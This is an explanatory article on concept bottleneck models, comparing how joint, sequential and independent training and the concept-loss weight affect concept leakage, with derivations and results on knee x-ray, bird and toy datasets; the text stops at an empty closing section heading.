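# How joint, sequential and independent training affect concept leakage in concept bottleneck models

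## Concept bottleneck models and the three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first estimates a short list of properties that people have named in advance, called concepts, and then predicts a label using only those estimates. The idea goes back to at least 2009, when researchers applied it to faces and animals. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave it its current name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and set out the training methods that later work compares.

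The leading example is a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with the help of a computer model. An ordinary image network takes the pixels of an x-ray and outputs a severity grade, and the radiologist has no direct way to find out whether the grade was based on a bone spur or a narrowed joint space. A concept bottleneck model first outputs a value for each of these findings, then computes the grade from those values. The radiologist can read and correct these values. If the model has scored a bone spur where she sees only an image artefact, she overwrites that value and the model recomputes the grade.

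The value labelled "bone spur" often holds more than information about bone spurs, although everything above assumes it holds little else. It can also carry hints about the grade itself or about other findings, which the second half of the model can use. Researchers call this leakage. The amount of leakage depends heavily on how the two halves of the model are trained, and joint training produced the most in the early tests.

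### The parts of the model

Let x be the input, c the list of k true concept values and y the label. The concept encoder g maps x to a list of concept outputs, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f maps concept values to a label, so the whole model is f(g(x)). In this model, f receives information about the input only through the k numbers in ĉ, which form the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues build such a model from an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to k units and adding a loss, a numerical penalty for error, that trains each unit to predict its concept. The training data must include concept labels, but at test time the model needs only the input. Task accuracy measures how well the model predicts y, and concept accuracy measures how well it predicts c.

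For a yes-or-no concept, g computes an unbounded score, the logit ℓ. The sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) squeezes that score into a probability between 0 and 1. A designer can hand f any of three things:

- the score itself (a logit concept);
- the probability (a soft concept), which Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, describe as a real-valued confidence that the concept is present;
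- a plain 0 or 1 (a hard concept), which comes from cutting the probability at a threshold, as in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022).

The choice between hard concepts and probabilities affects how much information the bottleneck can carry. Ten hard concepts can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different combinations of values, and f must give the same output for any two inputs that share a combination. Ten probabilities are not limited to 1,024 combinations. A reader would take bone-spur values of 0.71 and 0.93 both to mean "probably present", but f can give different outputs for them.

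The form of the concept values and the training scheme are in principle separate choices, but the literature tends to bundle them. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard CBM" only for an independently trained model with binary concepts, and "soft CBM" and "logit CBM" only for jointly trained ones. Comparing a "hard" model with a "soft" one in this sense therefore changes both the form of the concept values and the training scheme.

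An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with the true one at test time, as the radiologist did with the bone spur. The user can enter the true value directly for hard or soft concepts, but not for logits, because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 5th percentile of its values over the training data if the concept is absent, and to the 95th if it is present.

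An intervention changes a concept value inside the model, and it can improve the prediction even when the concept does not cause the outcome in the patient. For example, Koh and colleagues note that swelling in the knee may accompany severe arthritis without causing it, but correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade. An intervention can work only if the model uses its concept values to predict the label. If a network predicts concepts alongside the label, only as a side task, overwriting a concept does not change the predicted label. A model that predicts the label from both the concepts and the image does respond to interventions, but Koh and colleagues point out that a user cannot intervene on a single concept in isolation, because the direct path from the image to the label may carry information about that same concept.

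### The three training objectives

Koh and colleagues define three ways to fit g and f. L_C is the concept loss, summed over all concepts, and L_Y is the task loss, which penalises errors on the label. The index i runs over the training examples.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, each to the true concept values:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x_i),c_i\big),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i),y_i\big)$$

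The two parts meet only at test time, when f takes the outputs of g in place of the true concepts.

Sequential training obtains g in the same way and then freezes it. It fits f to what g puts out:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

Joint training fits both parts together on a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\,L_C\big(g(x_i),c_i\big)\Big]$$

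The concept-loss weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to task errors. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary end-to-end network whose training loss does not penalize concept errors.

Neural networks learn by following gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. In joint training, the gradient of the task loss passes back through f into g. If a slight shift in the bone-spur output would help f predict the right grade, training makes that shift unless it would raise the concept loss too much. In sequential and independent training, the gradient of the task loss does not reach g.

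| Training scheme | What f receives in training | What f receives at test time | Does the task loss send gradients into g? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values | Outputs of g | No |
| Sequential | Outputs of the frozen g | Outputs of g | No |
| Joint | Outputs of g, which is still changing | Outputs of g | Yes |

Independent training differs from the other two methods in the first column because its label predictor, f, learns from true concept values but receives estimates at test time. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), for instance, these estimates are probabilities, which the joint model passes to f from the start of training. Koh and colleagues have a similar mismatch on their classification task, where the independent f learns from zeros and ones while the sequential and joint versions take logits.

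Sequential and independent training fit g to the same objective, so the two models can share one encoder, and any difference in their behavior then comes from f. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) compares models with a concept oracle, a label predictor that receives the true concept values both in training and at test time. The oracle has the same f as the independent model and differs only in the input to f. If a model predicts the label better than the oracle does, its concept outputs must be supplying information that the true concepts lack, at least when the two label predictors are equally capable.

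Koh and colleagues had sensible reasons for letting f and g adapt to each other. In sequential training, f can learn to rely less on concepts that g predicts badly. Joint training also lets the model refine its version of the concepts to predict the label better. However, this freedom allows g to move the concept values away from what their names mean, which is a problem for anyone who wants to read them.

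### Leakage and completeness

Information theory makes this precise. The mutual information I(A;B) of two quantities is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, whether an umbrella in the hall is wet has high mutual information with the weather outside.

Take one concept, with true value C and output Ĉ, and a label Y. The true concept normally tells something about the label, or nobody would have put it in the model. Leakage to the label occurs when the output tells more than that:

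$$I(\hat C;Y) > I(C;Y)$$

The matching inequality for two different concepts i and j is

$$I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

meaning that the output for concept i tells more about concept j than the true value of concept i does. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states both conditions in this form, under the names task leakage and inter-concept leakage. Parisini and colleagues draw the same division, though for the second kind they compare pairs of outputs with pairs of true concepts.

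An invented example illustrates the first inequality. Suppose that half the knees in a collection have severe arthritis, and that a bone spur is present in three quarters of the severe knees and a quarter of the mild ones. Knowing whether there is a spur then gives about 0.19 bits of information about severity, out of the one bit needed to determine it. Suppose also that when there is a spur, the encoder outputs 0.9 for a severe knee and 0.7 for a mild one, and when there is no spur, it outputs 0.3 for a severe knee and 0.1 for a mild one. Every output falls on the correct side of 0.5, so by the usual measure the encoder makes no mistakes about spurs. Yet anyone who knows what the four values stand for can determine severity from the output, which therefore carries the full bit.

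Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, prefer a different quantity, the conditional mutual information

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid \hat C,C)$$

where H stands for the remaining uncertainty, or entropy, and C and Ĉ now denote the full lists of concepts and outputs. It measures how much the outputs still tell about the label once the true concepts are all known. The two definitions can disagree. If the bone-spur output also encodes joint-space narrowing, the first inequality can count this as leakage to the label, since narrowing helps to predict the grade. The conditional version does not count it, because narrowing is already on the list of true concepts. In the other direction, an encoder that is poor at detecting spurs may lose so much legitimate information that I(Ĉ;Y) stays below I(C;Y) even though the output carries some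 from outside the concepts. Neither quantity is easy to compute for real models. Soft and logit outputs are continuous, so researchers have to estimate it.

How much a model can gain from leakage depends on what the concepts leave out. A concept set is complete if it contains all the information in the input that is relevant to the label, which Espinosa Zarlenga writes as I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) writes incompleteness as p(y|c) ≠ p(y|c,x) and treats it as typical of real-world problems.

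A toy problem from Mahinpei and colleagues illustrates the difference between complete and incomplete concept sets. Three independent numbers are each as likely to be positive as negative, and the label indicates whether at least two of them are positive. The three concepts "first number positive", "second number positive" and "third number positive" form a complete set. Without the third concept, the set is incomplete, because the other two don't determine the label when the first two numbers differ in sign, which happens half the time.

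Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts measured in a local biopsy, such as the grade of the tumour. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment also depends on facts about the whole body that the local concepts don't cover. If the input contains traces of those facts, training favours encoding them in the values of the local concepts. When a clinician then corrects the tumour grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such gaps are the norm, partly because annotating every example with many concepts is expensive and partly because nobody can list every concept that future tasks will need.

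Completeness limits the leakage that Makonnen and colleagues measure. The encoder computes its outputs from the input alone, so given the concepts, the outputs contain no more information about the label than the input does, or I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ I(Y;X|C). If the concept set is complete, both quantities are zero. The two inequalities for single concepts give no such guarantee, because even with a complete set, the output for one concept can carry information about another.

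### The knee and bird datasets

Koh and colleagues tested their models on two collections of images, and later work on leakage returns to them, to the birds especially.

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which gathers images and clinical data from people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, and each observation is of one knee at one point in time. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to score severity. The concepts are ten ordinal scores for bone spurs, joint-space narrowing and sclerosis (hardening of the bone) in different parts of the joint. Radiologists use these findings to assign the grade, so the concepts are closely related to the label. Koh and colleagues started with 18 findings and dropped eight, such as cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of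 the training data.

Apart from joint-space narrowing, the Initiative scored these findings only for participants who had ever reached grade 2 in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. The concepts could then no longer separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the team merged the two grades and worked with four levels. They use regression to predict both the concepts and the grade, so f receives real numbers even though each true score takes only a few values.

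The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The task is to name the species. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts labelled each photograph for 312 binary attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. They often disagreed, for example over whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced these labels with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species.

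The knee concepts therefore describe individual images, while the bird concepts describe species. Two knees with the same grade can have different findings, and the ten findings may not determine the grade. On CUB, the species label determines the concept list. If no two species share a list, the list also determines the species, so the 112 concepts are complete by construction, regardless of what a particular photograph shows.

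The vote also changes what the encoder g has to learn. A crow whose wings are hidden behind a branch is still labelled "black wings", and g can predict that label only from the rest of the bird, which is close to recognising the species. Concept training on CUB therefore trains g to encode information about the label even before any task loss is applied. The concept labels for the knee x-rays encourage this much less, although the zeros entered for unscored patients do link some of the findings to the grade.

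## How joint training makes concept outputs carry the label

In joint training, the concept loss pulls each concept output toward the true concept value, while the task loss pulls it toward whatever value would make f predict the right label. When these values differ, training settles between them, at a point that depends on the label. The output then carries information about the label that the true concept value lacks.

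### Two pulls on one number

For a single training example, the derivative of the joint loss with respect to the output for concept j is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat c_j}=\frac{\partial L_Y\big(f(\hat c),y\big)}{\partial \hat c_j}+\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_C(\hat c,c)}{\partial \hat c_j}$$

Training backpropagates this sum to the weights of g. Without the task term, the gradient on g would be zero once the concept output matched its true value.

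The compromise is easy to calculate when both losses are squared errors, which suit graded scores like those for the knees. Take one concept and let f be a straight line, f(ĉ) = aĉ + b. Assume that g is flexible enough to set the output separately for each x-ray. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat c=\frac{\lambda\,c+a^2\,t}{\lambda+a^2},\qquad t=\frac{y-b}{a}$$

where t is the concept value at which f would predict the label exactly. The output is a weighted average of the true value c and the value t that suits the label. A larger λ moves it toward the true value.

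Consider two knees that both have a true narrowing score of 1, one with grade 1 and the other with grade 2. Let λ = 1 and f(ĉ) = 0.5ĉ + 1, so the predicted grade is exactly 1 when ĉ = 0 and exactly 2 when ĉ = 2. The formula gives concept outputs of 0.8 for the grade 1 knee and 1.2 for the grade 2 knee. Both round to 1, so a radiologist reads the correct score for each knee, but the grades can still be distinguished from the unrounded outputs.

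Joint training also updates f on these shifted outputs. A line fitted to only these two knees would have a slope of 2.5 instead of 0.5. With a steeper f, a smaller shift in the output is enough to signal the grade, and a smaller shift adds less concept loss. This works only if the x-rays differ in some way between the grades, because g can encode only information that is in its input.

Yes-or-no concept outputs can also carry extra information, because they can vary on either side of the 0.5 threshold without changing the predicted concept. The encoder in the invented bone-spur example used this variation to represent severity, with outputs of 0.9 or 0.7 when there was a spur and 0.3 or 0.1 when there was none. The usual concept loss for such outputs is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true value. An encoder that always outputs the correct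 0 or 1 has a concept loss of zero, while the four-valued encoder has an average concept loss of about 0.17. But if f receives only the true spur values, its average task loss is about 0.56 at best. With the four values, f can reduce the task loss to almost zero, provided it has a hidden layer and can learn to separate them. Both encoders have 100% concept accuracy, but at λ = 1 the leaking encoder has the lower total loss, about 0.17 compared with 0.56.

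When f receives logits, the task loss can change them even more freely. If a concept is present and its logit rises from 3 to 8, the concept loss falls only from 0.049 to 0.0003. Moving the logit up or down within that range therefore barely affects the concept loss, but it can change the input to f by up to five units.

A hard concept output can only be 0 or 1, so changing a correct output always makes it wrong. If a mild knee has a spur, for example, changing the output from 1 to 0 lowers concept accuracy. The threshold also blocks the gradient, because a small change in the underlying score almost never changes the 0 or 1 that f receives.

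Parisini and colleagues plotted this effect in a small synthetic problem with two binary concepts, where the label is positive if at least one concept is present. In their hard model, whose encoder trains without the task loss, the outputs for the first concept cluster near 0 and 1, apart from some uncertain cases near 0.5. In a jointly trained soft model with λ = 1, the outputs also separate according to the label and the second concept. Thresholding the outputs at 0.5 gives essentially the same concept accuracy for both models. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of the first concept's outputs looks more like the label's distribution than the concept's.

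### Predicting the grade from a single finding

To look for this effect in the knee x-rays, Margeloiu and colleagues trained models whose bottleneck was a single number. They trained a joint, a sequential and an independent model for each of the ten findings, with that finding as the only concept. The joint models used λ = 1, the value Koh and colleagues chose. They then compared each model with the concept oracle for the same finding. A model that passes on only the finding should roughly match the oracle.

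The table gives the root mean square error on the grade, averaged over five random starts. Lower is better. All standard deviations were below 0.01.

| Finding | Joint | Sequential | Independent | Concept oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
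| 6 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, well below the oracle's 0.59 to 0.80. For the tenth finding, the error was 0.44 instead of 0.80, which makes the mean squared error about 70% lower. The sequential and independent models stayed close to the oracle. The sequential models had slightly lower errors than the oracle on nine of the ten findings, which suggests a smaller source of leakage that doesn't require a task gradient.

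The joint model's error also hardly depends on which finding it has. The oracle's error varies by 0.21 across the findings, because some of them reveal more about the grade than others. The joint model's error varies by only 0.06, and it is lowest for a finding on which the oracle does worst. If the joint outputs held mainly the named finding, the joint model's error should rise and fall with the oracle's. The joint models with one finding also came close to the 0.42 error of the joint model with all ten.

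A single finding is far from a complete concept set, so leakage can make an unusually large difference in this test. The test also covers only one value of λ, and Margeloiu and colleagues warn that the joint model is sensitive to that choice. They report errors for the grade but not for the findings, so their results don't show whether the joint model reached 0.44 while still predicting its finding correctly or by giving up much of its concept accuracy.

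The label predictors may also have differed in how well they used their inputs. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends the one-concept idea to address this. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first, then trains two linear classifiers to predict the label from the first few concepts. One classifier uses the true values and the other uses the model's outputs. The paper compares their F1 scores, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Both classifiers are of the same type and trained from scratch, so a gap between their scores reflects a difference in what their inputs contain. Leakage is easy to spot in the first concepts on the list because their true values carry almost no information about the label. For example, a model might raise its score for "male" by encoding the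 name of a basketball team in its output for "young".

### Which concepts the label predictor uses

Leakage should also change how f weighs the concepts. If the output for one concept reveals a lot about the label, f can rely on that output more than the true concept would justify. Margeloiu and colleagues checked this on the bird photographs with Integrated Gradients, a method that divides the credit for a network's prediction among its inputs. They calculated these shares for the concept oracle, a sequential model and a joint model with λ = 0.01, then measured the agreement between models with R², which is 1 for a perfect match.

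Agreement with the oracle was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model. Agreement between the two models was only 0.07. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the models use the predicted concepts as proxies for information about the label.

The order of the two scores fits the gradient argument, but their size is hard to interpret. The sequential model scored only 0.47 even though its encoder was trained without gradients from the task loss, so something other than joint training also lowers the agreement. A likely cause is redundancy in the bird data, where two label predictors can identify the same species from different subsets of the 112 concepts. The comparison also lacks a baseline showing how well two oracles trained from different random initializations agree.

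Espinosa Zarlenga cut the bird data to 22 concepts, trained linear label predictors and compared the five largest weights for each species. As a baseline, two independent models with different random starts shared 4.45 of the five on average. A jointly trained model with 500 extra units that had no concept labels shared only 2.01 with an independent model, so random variation alone doesn't explain the low overlap. But the extra units can also take places in the top five, so the result does not show that the concept outputs themselves had changed.

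Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a photograph influence each concept output. In both the joint and the independent models, the output for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the output for leg colour did not depend on the leg. Because the independent models share this fault, joint training cannot be its cause. A simpler explanation is that training on species-level concept labels rewards recognising the bird as a whole.

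Their further claim, that users may not be able to intervene effectively on joint models, has weaker support. It relies on a figure from Koh and colleagues, but the text describes the independent model as responding best to interventions, while the caption describes it as responding worst.

### A problem with one concept missing

Mahinpei and colleagues studied joint training on the toy problem with three independent numbers, where they knew exactly what each concept could reveal. The label is positive if at least two of the numbers are positive. They trained joint models on 2,000 examples, each with seven features computed from the numbers, such as the sum of their squares. Of the five values of λ they tried, 0.1 generally gave the best balance between concept and task accuracy.

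They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose f knows only whether the first two numbers are positive. A quarter of the time both are positive, and so is the label. A quarter of the time both are negative, and so is the label. In the remaining half, the signs differ and the third number decides. Half of all positive examples therefore fall in this mixed group, and so do half of all negative ones. Now draw one positive and one negative example at random. With probability 1/4, both come from the mixed group and f can only give them the same score. In every other case, the positive example scores higher. The best possible AUC is

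$$\frac34+\frac12\cdot\frac14=0.875$$

and the best possible accuracy is 75%, because f can only guess in the mixed group. A network that Mahinpei and colleagues trained on the true values of the two concepts reached exactly these figures. (Their paper also gives a theoretical ceiling of about 83% for accuracy, which is a slip.)

A jointly trained model with the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. It had no output for the third number, so information about that number must have passed through the two concept outputs. Mahinpei and colleagues confirmed this by using each output on its own to predict whether the third number was positive. The three numbers are independent, so an output that held only its own concept would score 0.5. The two outputs scored 0.75 and 0.74.

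An output that ranks its own concept perfectly can score at most 0.75. The score is based on pairs of examples, one with a positive third number and one with a negative third number. In a quarter of these pairs, the output's own concept ranks the positive example higher, and in another quarter it ranks it lower. In the remaining half, the two examples agree on that concept, so the output can rank them by the third number. The maximum is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. The actual outputs ranked their own concepts almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, so they ranked examples by the third number nearly as well as they could while still ranking their own concepts that accurately.

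When the bottleneck contains all three concepts, the joint model can predict the label without passing extra information through the concept outputs. Each output then ranked its own concept with an AUC of at least 0.9995, but it also predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, where 0.5 would mean no leakage. A small amount of label information would be enough to produce most of this leakage. By the same kind of counting, an output would predict each of the other concepts with an AUC of 0.625 if it ranked its own concept perfectly and, among examples with the same value for that concept, ranked those with a positive label first.

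Mahinpei and colleagues also added a third unit, without a concept label, to the two-concept model, hoping that it would capture the missing concept, the third number. The two labelled outputs still predicted the third number with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The unlabelled unit's AUC averaged 0.4 with a spread of 0.4, which the team interpreted as a failure to align consistently with the missing concept. That average may understate what the unit learned, because training doesn't fix the direction of an unlabelled unit, and an AUC near 0 carries as much information as one near 1, with the sign reversed. The large spread suggests that the unit captured the third number in at least some runs.

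All three models were trained jointly. Without a sequential or independent model trained on the same data, the experiment cannot show how much of the leakage, especially the milder leakage between concepts in the complete set, comes from the task gradient.

### Later results for and against

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) later compared the three training schemes directly in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, using three datasets. Morpho-MNIST consists of handwritten digits with six measured shape attributes, such as thickness and slant, each sorted into small, medium or large. The study used only 45 of the 112 concepts in the bird dataset. MIMIC holds records of intensive-care patients, and the task is to use the severity of failure in six organ systems to predict whether a patient will recover or die. The table gives task accuracy in percent. All three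 bottleneck models use the same type of label predictor.

| Dataset | Independent | Sequential | Joint, λ = 1 | Network without a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morpho-MNIST | 45.10 | 52.26 | 95.02 | 99.99 |
| Birds, 45 concepts | 53.74 | 65.23 | 69.37 | 84.35 |
| MIMIC | 82.55 | 83.34 | 83.44 | 92.74 |

The pattern in the knee results also appears in Morpho-MNIST, on a larger scale. Most digits can't be identified from coarse shape attributes, yet the joint model identified 95% of digits. Its concept accuracy was 87.92%, only two points below the separately trained encoder's 89.94%.

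Ragkousis and Parbhoo also located the extra information. They built a decision tree on the true concepts, using only the digits 6, 8 and 9 and three attributes, which sorted the images into 15 groups. Within each group, they checked whether a cut on one predicted probability could separate the digits further. This worked in three groups with the separately trained encoder, gaining at most 0.23 bits of information per cut, and in six groups with the jointly trained encoder, gaining up to 0.97 bits. Both maximums occurred in the same group, so the true concepts on that branch of the tree were the same and the difference came from the encoder.

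In 2025, Parisini and colleagues extended the missing-concept experiment to five datasets, including one based on Mahinpei and colleagues' toy problem. They trained soft joint models with complete and incomplete concept sets at three levels of λ, and measured how much more information each concept output carried about the label and the other concepts than the true concept values did. The models with incomplete sets leaked more in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and λ.

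On MIMIC, the network without a bottleneck was more than nine points ahead of the sequential model. The patient records therefore seem to contain useful information that the concepts miss, though the network without a bottleneck may also have had other advantages. But joint training closed only about 1% of that gap, compared with 22% for the birds and 90% for Morpho-MNIST. The gradient argument explains the direction in which the task loss pushes the outputs, but it doesn't predict how much information they will carry.

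Results from 2026 on the birds are also mixed. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) puts the concepts in a fixed order and trains several label predictors together, each using more of the list than the one before, so that the first 16 concepts can be used on their own. An ordinary joint model with 16 concepts reached 65.84% accuracy, and the nested model reached 63.24% with its first 16. The paper attributes the difference to the ordinary model's greater freedom to distort its concepts for the task. But a sequential version of the nested model, in which the task loss never reaches the encoder, reached 72.09% with 16 concepts. If the freedom to distort concepts were the main influence on accuracy, the sequential version should have done worst. The models may have differed in other training settings, and the species-level concept labels could also explain part of the result.

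The clearest case of joint training doing little harm comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained teams of game-playing agents whose networks first estimate concepts, such as which way a teammate is facing, and then choose an action. In a simple cooking game, jointly and sequentially trained agents earned about the same reward. In another game, Clean Up, Grupen replaced all of the jointly trained agents' concept estimates with the true values at every step. The agents' reward fell only slightly, though it should have fallen much more if they depended on hidden information in the estimates. Grupen took this as a sign that some leakage exists but that the agents mostly encode the true concepts.

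Several differences from the image experiments could explain this, and the most important is probably what the concepts cover. Grupen took the concept labels from the game itself, and for λ up to 0.5 the agents earned as much reward as agents without a bottleneck. Grupen reads this as evidence that the concept set is sufficient, in which case hidden information about the task would add little. That reading isn't certain, because a joint model can also match an unrestricted one by leaking. The sequential agents' results support it somewhat, since they did equally well with no task gradient in their encoders, though only in the cooking game.

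The comparison is also less strict than the image comparisons. Grupen approximated sequential training by blocking the gradient between the two halves of the network while both kept learning, and did not include independent training. In the cooking game, each agent has its own supply of ingredients and can succeed without coordinating with its teammate, so two very different encoders could earn the same reward. The test with true concept values is more direct, but it covers only the jointly trained agents and detects leaked information only to the extent that their choices depend on it.

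## How the weight on the concept loss changes leakage

In joint training, moving a concept output away from the true value can lower the task loss, and the concept-loss weight λ sets the penalty for that move. But when the encoder is unsure about a concept, the penalty for a very small move is close to zero at any λ, so raising λ tends to reduce leakage without removing it.

### The two ends of the scale

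At λ = 0, concept errors add nothing to the training loss. The k numbers in the bottleneck can hold whatever helps f predict the label, in any order and on any scale, so their concept names are meaningless. Koh and colleagues trained a network of this kind as their standard model for comparison, and Parisini and colleagues call it a black box.

To see what happens at the other end, divide the joint loss by λ, which doesn't change which model minimises it:

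$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,L_Y\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+L_C\big(g(x),c\big)$$

As λ grows, g depends more on the concept loss and less on the label loss. The label predictor f doesn't appear in the concept loss, so even at a very large λ, the best f is the one that best predicts the label from the outputs of g. Joint training therefore approaches sequential training, which has its own leakage problem. No value of λ produces independent training, because in joint training, f always learns from the outputs of g rather than the true concept values.

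Training with a very small λ can give quite different results from training with λ = 0. Many combinations of g and f may predict the label equally well, and even a tiny concept loss then favours the combination whose concept predictions are most accurate. A joint model can therefore predict its concepts accurately at a small λ, as long as doing so doesn't make the label harder to predict.

### The best shift for one output

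Between the two ends, a short calculation gives the size of the shift. Suppose that an x-ray is blurred where a bone spur might be, and that a spur is present in a fraction p of all knees whose x-rays look like this one. A calibrated encoder outputs p. If it outputs q instead, the expected cross-entropy is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at q = p. The curve is flat at its lowest point, and its second derivative there is 1/(p(1−p)). Shifting the output by a small amount δ therefore raises the expected concept loss by about δ²/(2p(1−p)).

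The task loss usually isn't flat at the same point, because the value that best describes the spur is not necessarily the value that best helps f predict the grade. Let a be the rate at which the task loss falls as the output rises. (In the earlier squared-error example, a stood for the slope of f.) A small shift then lowers the task loss by about aδ, and the joint loss changes by

$$\lambda\,\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}-a\,\delta$$

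Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives the best shift:

$$\delta^*=\frac{a\,p(1-p)}{\lambda}$$

With p = 0.7 and a = 0.1, the best shift is 0.021 at λ = 1 and 0.21 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.01, the formula gives 2.1, which is impossible because a probability can't shift by more than 1. The approximation fails here because cross-entropy rises much more steeply near 0 and 1 than the squared term does.

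Keeping the exact cross-entropy, but still letting the task loss fall at the constant rate a, gives the condition

$$q-p=\frac{a}{\lambda}\,q(1-q)$$

The table applies it to two x-rays that both have a 0.7 chance of showing a spur. The rest of one image suggests severe arthritis, so a higher output lowers the task loss. The rest of the other image suggests mild arthritis, so a lower output lowers the task loss at the same rate.

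| λ | Shift from the approximation | Exact output, severe-looking knee | Exact output, mild-looking knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

At λ = 1, a radiologist would read both outputs as "probably a spur". At λ = 0.1, the output for the mild-looking knee drops below 0.5, so the predicted concept changes to "no spur". At λ = 0.01, the output is close to a severity score, although it is still called "bone spur".

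A shift raises the concept loss in proportion to its square but lowers the task loss in proportion to its size. For any uncertain concept that affects the task loss, some small shift therefore lowers the total loss at every finite λ. Making λ ten times larger makes the best shift ten times smaller. At λ = 1, the shift of 0.021 adds only about 0.001 to the concept loss.

Uncertain concepts shift the most. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so for the same a and λ the output moves about 25 times as far when p = 0.5. For a spur that is certainly present, the concept loss is −ln q. Lowering the output from 1 initially raises the weighted concept loss by λ per unit, so the output stays at 1 unless the task loss falls faster than that. For the mild-looking knee, whose task loss falls at a rate of 0.1, the output stays at 1 for any λ of at least 0.1 but drops to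 0.1 at λ = 0.01. Easily recognised concepts may therefore leak very little until λ falls below some value, and then leak a great deal.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation holds f fixed, but joint training also updates f. The rate a depends partly on how steeply f responds to the concept output. If f doubles its weight on the bone-spur output, a doubles too, at least initially, and so does the best shift. As in the two-knee example, a steeper f can also achieve the same effect with smaller shifts, which partly offsets a larger λ.

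This works less well when the outputs already vary for legitimate reasons. Some knees have a true 0.68 chance of showing a spur, and f receives the same value for them as for the mild-looking knee whose output moved from 0.70 to 0.68. A steep f would also exaggerate these ordinary differences and predict the wrong grade for some knees. Raising λ can therefore reduce the information that leaks as well as the size of the shift, because a smaller shift is harder to distinguish from normal variation.

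The calculation also assumes that g can set the output for each x-ray separately. A real encoder shares its weights across all inputs and concepts, so changing one output changes others. A large network may also memorise the concept labels of its training examples, in which case even blurred x-rays count as certain during training. The formula is therefore a guide to how λ, a and uncertainty interact, but its values shouldn't be used as predictions for a particular network.

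Leakage adds less concept loss when it is spread across several concepts. Suppose f gives equal weight to ten equally uncertain outputs. Moving each by 0.01 has the same combined effect on f as moving one by 0.1, but adds only a tenth as much concept loss. A model with many concepts can therefore pass on a useful amount of information while each output, on its own, seems almost correct.

If f receives logits, a different pattern appears. Let a now be the rate at which the task loss falls per unit of logit. The best logit ℓ satisfies

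$$\sigma(\ell)=p+\frac{a}{\lambda}$$

With a/λ = 0.005, an output with p = 0.5 moves by 0.02 logit units, while one with p = 0.99 moves by 0.70. The most confident outputs now shift the most, because f receives logits. If p + a/λ reaches 1, no finite logit is large enough, and the logit keeps growing until the task loss falls more slowly. The same λ therefore restrains logits much less than probabilities when the encoder is confident.

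### How Koh and colleagues chose λ

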